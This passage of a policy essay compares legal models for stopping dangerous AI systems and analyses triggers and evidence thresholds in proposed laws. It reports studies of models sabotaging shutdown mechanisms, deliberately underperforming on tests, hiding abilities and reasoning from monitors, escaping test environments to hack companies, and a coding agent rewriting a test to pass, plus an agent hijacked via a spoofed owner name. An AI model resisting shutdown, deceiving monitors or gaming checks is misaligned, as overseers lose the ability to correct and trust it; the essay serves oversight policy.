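The law's most valuable feature for AI is that it requires regulators to justify delay, whereas most laws on emergency powers focus on preventing officials from acting too readily. A regulator that leaves a critically undercapitalised bank open must write down why, and the decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, a receiver must take over, with a narrow exception for banks that are recovering. When a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must generally investigate how the regulator supervised the bank, including whether it acted too late.

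Resolution, the process for dealing with a failed bank, also allows control to change hands without cutting off service. A receiver can remove the bank's managers over a weekend and give insured depositors access to their money on Monday. The same approach would suit a failing AI developer whose customers include hospitals, because a temporary manager could secure the model weights and keep essential services running.

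But AI has nothing comparable to a capital ratio. Regulators could set thresholds on tests of hacking or biological knowledge, but those tests measure what a model can do much better than they predict what it will do. A model may also distort its own results. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests where a high score would have kept them from being deployed, and one in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability until it received a password. Banks can falsify their accounts too, but an auditor can check the accounts against the underlying loans.

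Even a bank's reported ratios can fail to show sudden trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's last reported ratios put it in the top category, but in March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed it the next day on grounds other than those ratios. Test results would likewise not show a dangerous capability that appeared between two tests, so an AI law with numerical triggers would also need a power to act on other evidence.

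### The enforcement pyramid

Many regulators have no ratio that triggers action, and they choose each step by how the company responded to the last one. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, turned this practice into a theory. Its enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion at the base and rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence to withdrawal of the licence at the top. Most cases should end near the bottom. The regulator moves up if the company keeps breaking the rules and back down if it starts to comply. Courts or tribunals can usually review the penalties.

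Persuasion costs a regulator little money, and immediate punishment may make companies that intended to comply less cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion would work better when a company knew the regulator could put it out of business. This works only if the company understands the warning, wants to avoid the penalty and can change what it does.

An AI developer usually satisfies these conditions. But the most severe threat, shutting the developer down, may not be credible if the government needs the developer's models for its own defence. A mild first step is also a poor choice when a single breach could kill many people, since the overseer may not get a second chance to be tougher.

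The AI system itself is a much worse fit. A fine takes nothing from it, and written warnings have uncertain effects. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez summarises, ran more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models had to finish a task while a shutdown mechanism could interrupt them. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's messages.

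These situations were artificial, so they show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. In another benchmark with more realistic, harmless tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. Agents can also obey too readily. After a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, one agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a system to obey an instruction to stop, and must also prevent strangers from giving one.

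In his later work, Braithwaite allows for this kind of target, recommending persuasion for those who want to comply, deterrence for those who calculate whether to comply, and incapacitation for those who are incompetent or irrational. An overseer can apply different parts of the pyramid to the company and its system at once. For example, a regulator might send a cooperative developer a warning letter, and within the same minute the developer might revoke the agent's passwords.

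### From the escalator to the grounded aircraft

Deterrence has never worked on machines, so the law of emergency stops does not depend on it. Perez traces that law through three kinds of engineered stop, which he calls simple, sequenced and networked. His fourth kind covers agentic AI, where control is divided among many parties and the system may work against the stop.

The escalator's emergency stop is the simple case because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button, but getting people to use it is hard. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. After the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, the local transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about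 two minutes. An AI developer can similarly let any engineer on duty halt an agent without asking permission. It could hardly offer a public button for a model with millions of users, because most of them could not recognise the danger and a few would press it for fun.

A chemical plant needs a sequenced shutdown. Sensors compare pressure or temperature with thresholds that engineers set in advance, and several layers of protection follow, from an operator's response to an alarm, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. The thresholds don't help if operators misunderstand the alarms. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar drainage problem, and a toxic release killed four workers. The protective layers can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the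 safety controllers, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An AI overseer should expect the same weakness in any stop mechanism that the AI system can reach.

The power to stop a plant is also graduated. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant and must instead recommend seeking a court order. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own order, for up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable. European law goes further and requires governments to ban plants with seriously deficient safety measures from operating.

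A stopped train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 therefore required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Treating silence as danger would also be valuable for AI agents that work across several companies, because an agent that lost contact with its overseer would pause. Railways could enforce this rule because every train ran on their tracks and every driver followed their rulebook. AI agents have no common rulebook, and some operators would ignore one.

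Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of one model at once. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, Europe the next day and the United States on 13 March. The American order came before any finding about the cause. It let aircraft already in the air land as planned, and it set no end date. Regulators lifted it in November 2020, once they had specified the software changes and other corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Regulators can also act on a single feature and leave the machines in use. In 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over a steering feature, through a software update that added alerts and restrictions.

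Grounding an aircraft type, like recalling a product, suits a flaw that every copy shares. It works because airlines obey, every aircraft has a registered owner and nobody can hide an airliner for long. None of this is true of an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after 346 people had died. If an AI rule required similar proof, the overseer would act too late in the worst cases.

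### How a stop can cause harm

In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following railway instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

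Stopping can also lead people into new dangers. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when a London Underground train filled with smoke at Holland Park station. The stop mechanism worked as its designers intended, but the doors stayed shut and nobody told the passengers that the driver had received the signal, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

Abruptly stopping an AI agent could leave a hospital's records half moved between databases or a large financial trade half finished. Perez notes that someone must also close each task the system had scheduled and each instruction it had sent. The overseer must then secure the stopped system by changing passwords and guarding the weights. Canadian regulators took a similar approach after the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, when they set rules on how railways must secure unattended trains. Users need to be told that the system has been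 stopped and what to do next, because they may otherwise improvise and make things worse.

Operators should prepare an orderly shutdown because an abrupt one carries these risks, but they should not let an attack continue while engineers complete it. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and winding a machine down under control. AI systems need both options, and their operators should find out before an emergency which tasks would fail if stopped abruptly.

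### Which model fits which case

The table lists what each model assumes about its usual target. If an assumption does not hold in an AI case, that case requires a different model or a substitute for the missing part.

| Model | Measurable trigger | Target that can be deterred | Target in one place | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police force | No, an officer's judgment | Helpful, but not required | Yes | Seconds may be enough |
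| Quarantine | Partly, exposure or a test | No | Yes | Hours to days |
| Civil commitment | No, expert prediction | No | Yes | Days or more |
| Bank resolution | Yes, capital ratios | Yes, owners and managers | Partly, one legal entity | Usually weeks or months |
| Enforcement pyramid | Partly, a detectable breach | Yes | No, but a known company | Several rounds |
| Escalator button | No, a visible danger | No | Yes | Seconds |
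| Process plant | Yes, sensor readings | No | Yes | Enough for an orderly sequence |
| Railway stop | Partly, signals and alarms | No | No, one managed network | Enough to warn other trains |
| Aircraft grounding | No, evidence of a shared flaw | Yes, the operators | No, but a traceable fleet | Days |

The escalator's emergency stop button is the best example to follow when an agent is doing obvious damage inside its developer's own systems, because the nearest competent person should be able to stop it and explain later. Quarantine is better for a model that has shown worrying signs but done no harm, provided that someone sets dates for review. If the flaw is in the weights of a widely used model, a regulator should follow the example of aircraft grounding, withdraw every copy it can reach and allow the model back into use when the developer has proved that the flaw is fixed. Bank resolution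 suits a developer that is failing or has become untrustworthy while other people depend on its services. The enforcement pyramid is enough for ordinary breaches by a company that responds to its regulator.

Agents that work across several companies need something like the railway's shared signals, and a system that runs a power grid needs a shutdown sequence like a plant's. No older model covers a system that resists being stopped and has copies its overseers can't reach. Overseers can still borrow parts of the older models, such as the railway's rule that a train stops when it receives no signal and the plant's several layers of protection, but they would have to install them before the system escaped.

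## What counts as sufficient cause

Lawmakers have not settled what the overseer of an AI system needs before it intervenes, whereas a police officer needs a suspected crime and a bank regulator needs a low capital ratio. Their proposals, and the debate around them, contain seven possible causes. Two are harm that has happened and harm that is about to happen. Three concern control: a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, conceals something from its monitors, or does something that nobody authorised. The other two are a dangerous capability and misuse by people.

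A cause is sufficient if it could on its own justify an official in ordering at least a mild, temporary measure. Harsher measures require more justification, and a developer needs less to pause its own model.

### Harm that has happened or is about to happen

Serious harm that has already happened is the least controversial cause for intervention because nobody has to predict it. Past harm matters only because it may continue or happen again, since a shutdown cannot undo it and punishing a machine deters nothing. If a hospital's software caused a death through a fault that engineers have since repaired, stopping the software now protects nobody. Often, though, nobody yet knows whether the fault is gone, and an overseer can then stop the system first and leave the developer to show what went wrong, as regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

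A raw count of deaths can be misleading when a system is widely used. Suppose software that drives a million cars causes ten deaths in a year, and human drivers would have caused a hundred. The ten deaths are a good reason to investigate the software, but not to replace it with human drivers.

The case for acting earlier is that the first harm might be too large to recover from. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, makes this case in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took almost the same steps as an attempted takeover would, although they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He thinks there is a risk that a swarm of agents could overthrow a government as early as 2027.

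Officials could abuse this cause by calling any worry imminent. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article from Bureau of AI, a small governance site, makes a similar complaint about the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal outlined in November 2026. The Act would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but the outline gives no criteria for recognising one. No statute could list every dangerous situation, so officials must use some judgment, but lawmakers can still require them to name the harm, who would suffer it and how the system would cause it. An agent that has obtained a bank's passwords and begun to test transfers would meet that requirement, but a general fear of takeover would not. Christiano's argument therefore supports slowing the whole industry, which he favours, better than it supports an order against one system.

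### Interference with a shutdown

An overseer that can still stop a system can correct most of its other mistakes about that system. Interference with a shutdown removes this protection, perhaps long before anyone gets hurt.

Resistance to shutdown can also have mundane causes. Many operators install programs that restart any software that stops unexpectedly, and such a program could restart an agent a minute after an engineer shut it down. An agent might also delete a shutdown script because a user told it to clear out unused files. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who disclaim special expertise in AI, argues that there is little evidence that agents in cases like the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. This is a fair caution against inferring a will to survive from a log file, but a system that doesn't respond to a stop command has to be taken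 out of service whatever the cause.

People disagree about whether resistance to shutdown is itself sufficient cause to intervene or only evidence of some other danger. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for responding to systems outside human control, cites shutdown resistance, scheming and deception as evidence that loss of control is a realistic near-term concern. If resistance is only evidence, the developer can end a suspension by showing that the agent misread an instruction. If it is sufficient cause, the developer must also show that the next shutdown will work.

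The example of a chess program on an unconnected laptop seems to support the first view. If the program deleted its own shutdown script, it would threaten nobody, and its owner could take out the battery. Defenders of the second view usually compare resisting shutdown to resisting arrest, which can be an offence even for someone innocent of the original crime. That comparison depends on a duty to obey the law, which an AI system probably lacks.

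It is better to place the duty on the company, which should not run a powerful agent that it cannot stop. Similarly, driving without working brakes is an offence even if the driver hits nobody, because other road users should not have to rely on luck. The chess program shows only that this duty is limited to systems that could do serious harm. For those systems, resistance is sufficient cause for a suspension until the developer has repaired the stop mechanism, even if the resistance has an innocent explanation. Resistance alone cannot justify deletion, because a repair would fix the problem.

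Some conduct that looks like resistance is harmless. A model may output an objection to its shutdown while the shutdown goes ahead. An agent may also refuse an instruction from someone who has no right to give it.

### Concealment and unauthorised action

Concealment makes the evidence for every other cause less reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. Christiano says that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. A clean record after a correction may therefore mean either that the fault is gone or that monitors can no longer detect it.

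Concealment is hard to define, however. No model's written reasoning is a complete record of how it produced its answer. The companies that look hardest for concealment will also find the most, and they will look less hard if each finding can lead to a government order.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable general-purpose models, avoids much of this trouble. Developers must report that a model has deceived them to get around their controls only if it did so outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 requires reports and doesn't authorize anyone to stop a model, but the same two limits would suit an emergency power. An official could then act when a model concealed something important, and developers could still elicit concealment in tests without triggering the power.

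Unauthorised action can justify an intervention even when it does no damage. Someone who breaks into an office and takes nothing has still wronged its owner, and the next break-in may be worse. According to Bureau of AI, an updated federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would impose civil penalties for near misses. But agents overstep their instructions in small ways all the time, for example by editing a file that nobody asked them to touch, so allowing an official order for every overstep would make agents impractical to run.

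One consideration is whose permission the agent lacked. A user can deal with an agent that exceeds their instructions and affects nobody else, but other people have a stake in stopping one that enters an outsider's network or removes a safety restriction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades such events by their severity and persistence, from deviation to a strict loss of control. An agent that edits one wrong file and stops is at the bottom of that scale.

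### Dangerous capability and misuse by people

Governments already restrict some things because of the harm they could cause. Only two laboratories in the world may keep the smallpox virus, and a third can be refused without proof that it would release the virus. A model that could guide a novice through making a similar pathogen might deserve the same caution. If thieves copied its weights, an overseer could not recover every copy, so waiting for the first misuse might mean acting too late.

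A dangerous ability does not show how anyone will use it. Expert virologists know how to do terrible harm, but we don't imprison them for that knowledge. Many dangerous abilities are also useful, as they were to the cyber defenders who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Leading developers' models tend to have similar abilities, so a rule against an ability could justify stopping all of them at once.

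The comparison with the virologist is limited because a model, unlike her, can be stolen and run as a million copies. This difference justifies conditions on how a developer guards the model's weights and who may use it. If the developer meets those conditions, the model's capability gives an official no further reason to intervene. If the developer does not, the official has sufficient cause because the model has the capability without adequate safeguards. Capability alone would be sufficient only if no available safeguard could contain it, and an official who claims this should have to explain why limits on access would fail.

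California's recommendations of November 2026 come close to treating one capability as sufficient cause. They would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. The main worry is that researchers would have less and less time to test each new model. As Business Standard notes, nobody has achieved full self-improvement, but partial automation is already normal. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A company could easily evade a cap that applied only "without human input" by having one employee approve each step, but a cap on all AI-assisted research would stop ordinary work. A limit on the computing power a company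 devotes to automated research would be easier to check, and the recommendations would require companies to disclose that figure.

Misuse by people can justify stopping a system when the developer cannot separate the dangerous users from the rest. Most misuse does not, because the developer can block the accounts and the police can arrest the people responsible. But if someone publishes a prompt that gets any user past a model's restrictions on weapons, the fault is in the system, and blocking accounts one by one will not fix it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) lists help with weapons of mass destruction alongside loss of control as ways AI could cause a disaster.

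People who doubt that AI will ever "go rogue" have particular reason to care about capability and misuse. The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that governments and criminals can do great damage with software that is not autonomous.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act counts as an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of 23 July 2026, lists four kinds of "covered incident". The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples of such a scenario.

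| Clause | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident A | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | Whether a person's interference counts |
| Incident B | Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | The period over which to add up the losses |
| Incident C | A system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | How important the hidden matter must be |
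| Incident D | A loss-of-control scenario | How far the unintended goal must depart from the intended one |
| Scenario A | Acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context | What "high-stakes" means |
| Scenario B | Altering operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation | Whether trivial settings count |
| Scenario C | Subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | How this differs from Incidents A and C |
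| Scenario D | Gaining unauthorised access to its own weights | Whether reading them is as serious as copying them |

The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million apply only to Incident B. The $100 million threshold is low for a widely used product. In July 2024 an ordinary software error in an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The lower figures in the House bill are defensible because meeting them permits a proportionate order and does not require a shutdown. Leaving out injuries is harder to defend. A system that blinded a thousand people would not meet the test for Incident B unless the economic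 damage reached $100 million.

It is unclear whether Incident B covers misuse. The conduct must be unintended by "a developer or operator", and the bill does not define "operator". If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital, the developer did not intend the attack, and the word "or" suggests that this is enough. A company could answer that the criminal was the operator and intended the attack.

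The House bill defines loss of control much more broadly than is usual. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for failures of oversight that lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher confines it to systems that operate outside anyone's control. The bill requires neither harm nor difficulty in correcting the system. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could call this a loss of control.

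Incident D is broad enough that the thresholds matter mainly for malfunctions, as when a medical system pursues the right goal but miscalculates the dose. A system that kills nine people while pursuing an unintended goal qualifies under Incident D even if it meets no threshold.

The bill would require the Secretary to revise each year which companies and systems it covers, but would not let the Secretary change the definition of an incident. As introduced, it covers a system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The law would therefore not apply to a laboratory that had never released a model, regardless of what its model did.

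The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Under the bill's readiness rules, however, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have graduated measures ready for when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A company might therefore have to be able to slow or suspend its model in response to a risk, even though the Secretary could not order it to do so until an incident had occurred.

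The Secretary can use the bill's emergency power before anyone is hurt, because interference and concealment count as incidents. But the Secretary would have no incident to cite if the warning came from somewhere other than the system's conduct, such as intelligence that a criminal group would use a model against hospitals the next morning. Elsewhere, the bill lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that is "about to occur". Congress could use the same words in the emergency power, provided it also required officials to specify the harm they expected.

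### When a system leaves its test environment

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, and developers would do less of it if each flaw they found could bring a federal order. But the attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, and Anadolu Agency concluded in an explainer that it would not necessarily have activated the bill. It was not an isolated case. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

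A developer's lawyer would argue that a test that goes wrong is still a test. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that nobody controls the environment once the system is inside another company's network. The lawyer could then point out that this condition applies only to red-teaming, and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

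The government has the better argument, because the exclusion exists to protect experiments and the outside company never agreed to be part of one. A court could still decide either way under the current wording. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment. SB 53's exclusion for deception is already narrower, since a test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. Training is not testing in the ordinary sense, so an escape during a training run would probably count as an incident even under the current wording.

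### Triggers in California, the European Union and company policies

California law already requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. The recommendations of 18 November 2026 would add a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but the governor's announcement does not define "emergency". Press reports describe the trigger more fully, as evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike the trigger in the House bill, it does not require an incident.

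The plan also makes the company's own failure part of the cause. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would step in when companies refuse to contain a system. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* also includes companies that are unable to act, and gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples. The wider version is better because the narrower one would exclude a company that is trying hard and failing, which may need the state's help more than any other. The House bill does not require any failure by the company, so the Secretary could order a company to do what it was already doing.

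The EU AI Act relies more on forecasts. The European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. A systemic risk arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, and its effects on health, safety or fundamental rights need only be reasonably foreseeable. The Commission can therefore act before any incident and without evidence that the model has an unintended goal. It can also act when a provider has broken its legal duties, for instance by withholding documents.

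Company policies mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has levels for models that might reason well enough to undermine human control. Because a company doesn't have to publicly justify holding back its own product, it can set early triggers, and it can also change them when they become inconvenient.

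| Cause | House bill | California's plan | EU AI Act | OpenAI's 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm done | Yes, above the thresholds | If the danger continues | As evidence of systemic risk | Not a threshold |
| Harm about to happen | Only after an incident | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes, if systemic | Not a threshold |
| Interference, concealment or unauthorised action | Yes, even without harm | If it creates a serious risk of losing control | As evidence of systemic risk | A subject for research, without set thresholds |
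| Dangerous capability | No | For self-improvement | If it creates a systemic risk | Yes, without adequate safeguards |
| Misuse by people | Unclear | If catastrophe is imminent | Yes, if systemic | Through capability thresholds |

All four cite danger to many lives and concern about losing control of a system. They differ most over conduct that has harmed nobody. The House bill would let an official act on a single act of concealment, while California would ask whether the concealment pointed to a serious loss of control. California's approach is better for small deviations, which are common and mostly harmless. But when a powerful system has defeated its own stop mechanism, officials should not have to wait for proof of a further danger, and the House bill rightly lets them act. Capability remains the most disputed cause, because a government would have to act on tests of what a model can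 do, before the model has done anything wrong.

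## How strong the evidence must be before acting

An overseer who acts on a warning sign, before a system has harmed anyone, will sometimes stop a harmless system. The evidence the overseer needs depends on how bad that mistake would be compared with waiting for proof and acting too late. Wrongly suspending a product for a day does limited damage, so weaker evidence can justify suspending a system than deleting it.

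### A threshold for action

Decision theorists compare such mistakes by their expected cost, meaning the average over many similar cases. Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if nobody intervenes, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of the risk that a measure would remove, and *C* the cost of the measure, including what users lose. If the overseer does nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The measure reduces that loss by *p* × *e* × *L*, but it costs *C* whether or not the system was dangerous. It is worth taking when

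*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

In an invented example, a model could cause a loss of $10 billion, and stopping it would remove 80% of the risk. If a suspension costs $200 million, it is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above 2.5%, which is $200 million divided by $8 billion. If deleting the model costs $5 billion, because the developer would have to train a replacement, the threshold rises to 62.5%. The example counts everything in dollars, which avoids the harder problem of weighing deaths against lost service.

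An overseer can easily overestimate *e*, the share of the risk that a shutdown removes, because a shutdown can miss copies of the system elsewhere. If such copies reduce *e* to 0.1, the threshold for the same suspension rises from 2.5% to 20%. The system is just as worrying, but the suspension would cost $200 million and remove little of the risk, so the overseer should look for a measure that reaches more of the copies.

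The threshold must also fall as the possible loss grows. *Removable Defects* (2026), a theoretical paper on when systems should escalate difficult cases, concludes that a detector must flag cases on weaker evidence when more could be lost, and that an escalation threshold nobody can adjust is a design fault. Copying the fixed capital ratios that trigger action against banks would have this drawback. If a utility connects a model to the power grid and the possible loss becomes ten times larger, the threshold for suspension falls to 0.25%, even if the model's score on a hacking test stays the same.

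An overseer who knows only the probability of danger cannot decide whether to intervene. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises that omit either the harm from a needless intervention or the harm from a missed danger. The correct answer is to state a probability and make no decision, because the threshold for acting depends on both harms. Likewise, a laboratory's estimate that its model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster is not enough to decide whether to suspend it. Somebody also has to find out what harm a suspension would do, and the laboratory's safety team may not know which hospitals depend on the model.

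### Standards of proof as probabilities

Courts apply a similar idea. Civil courts ordinarily require only that a claim be more likely true than not, because they consider a wrong verdict for either side equally bad. Criminal courts require stronger proof because they consider convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Judges rarely attach numbers to these standards and disagree when they do. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the federal judge Jack Weinstein reported a survey of his colleagues, who put clear and convincing evidence at roughly 60% to 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at roughly 76% to 95%.

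The table's last column shows how much a measure would have to cost in the invented example for the formula to give the same threshold.

| Standard | Rough probability | Matching cost of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion, enough for a brief police stop | No agreed figure, but below 50% | Below $4 billion |
| More likely than not | Just over 50% | $4 billion |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 60% to 75% | $4.8 billion to $6 billion |
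| Beyond reasonable doubt | 76% to 95% | $6.1 billion to $7.6 billion |

The $5 billion deletion calls for clear and convincing evidence, the standard the U.S. Supreme Court chose for civil commitment. The $200 million suspension is more like a brief police stop, which requires less evidence. If a statute made officials prove that a danger was more likely than not before issuing any order, they could not suspend the model until the danger was twenty times as likely as it had to be for suspension to be worthwhile.

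Some AI laws use looser wording, as Perez shows. Under the EU AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend it when it has "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. This low standard is sensible because the business gives up only its own use of the product. A South Korean law lets government agencies require an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm" to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's AI law generally lets the authorities suspend a system only after a serious incident, which is too demanding a standard for a minor, temporary measure. Perez also warns that some catastrophes may unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. A high standard of proof would do the most damage in those cases, because the evidence needed to meet it would come only after the harm.

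### What one alarm shows

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, in the sense that it would cause the $10 billion loss if nobody stopped it. A test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and, mistakenly, for 2% of harmless ones. It is tempting to conclude that a model that sets off the alarm is probably dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a very different answer. The prior is the probability before the test:

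probability after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

= (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

Suppose 100 of 100,000 models are dangerous. A test flags 90 of them, but it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless models. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged models are dangerous. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap.

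Even so, the 4.3% probability that a flagged model is dangerous is above the 2.5% threshold, so the overseer should suspend every flagged model, even though about 96% of them would be harmless. The suspensions would cost about $418 billion in total and prevent about $720 billion in expected losses. Waiting for a probability of 50% would cost society more. Most of the affected companies would have good reason to feel wronged. The overseer can reduce the harm to them by keeping suspensions short, and perhaps by compensating developers whose models turn out to be safe.

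Real detectors can be less accurate than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools for detecting when an attacker has taken over an agent. One detector scored an attacked run above a harmless run about 88% of the time. But when it was set to catch about 80% of attacks, and attacks made up 2% of runs, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only about 1 alert in 250 would be correct. Accuracy also depended on which harmless runs the researchers included. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

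Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting the last few dangerous systems. If the test in the example detected every dangerous model, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that also stops 90% of attacks when 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack, but wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless interactions. About 47% of the interactions it blocked would be attacks. The paper also recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. For AI agents, one such decision might be whether to grant a request for new passwords.

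A second alarm is strong evidence if the tests are independent, meaning that a harmless model that fails the first is no more likely than other harmless models to fail the second. An independent second test with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 40 of the 1,998 harmless ones. A model that failed both tests would have about a 67% chance of being dangerous, just above the threshold for deletion.

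But tests of AI systems are rarely independent. Two tests may use similar questions or flag the same innocent habit as misconduct. If half of the harmless models that failed the first test also failed the second, the probability that a model failing both was harmful would be only 7.5%. AI systems may also behave differently during tests, so several tests could miss the same danger.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measured how much a second monitor adds. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a single guard model, which screens for misbehaviour, detected 44.1% of failures on average. A group of guard models did no better, at 42.5%. Adding a different kind of detector, a statistical measure of how unusual a case is, raised detection to 56.3%. An overseer who doubts an alarm should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as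 server logs, before repeating a similar test.

Detection rates this low would also change the decision in the example. An alarm from the single guard model would imply a 2.2% chance of danger, slightly too low to justify a suspension. An alarm from the combination would imply a 2.7% chance, barely enough to justify one.

### Suspending a system to learn more

The formula compares a measure with doing nothing, but an overseer usually has other options. In the example, suspension and deletion each remove 80% of the risk, so deletion costs $4.8 billion more for no extra benefit, even if the danger is certain. A probability above 62.5% is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify deletion. Deletion becomes reasonable when suspension would leave much more of the risk in place, for example because thieves are about to steal the stored weights. If suspension removed only 20% of the risk,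 deletion would be better once the probability exceeded 80%.

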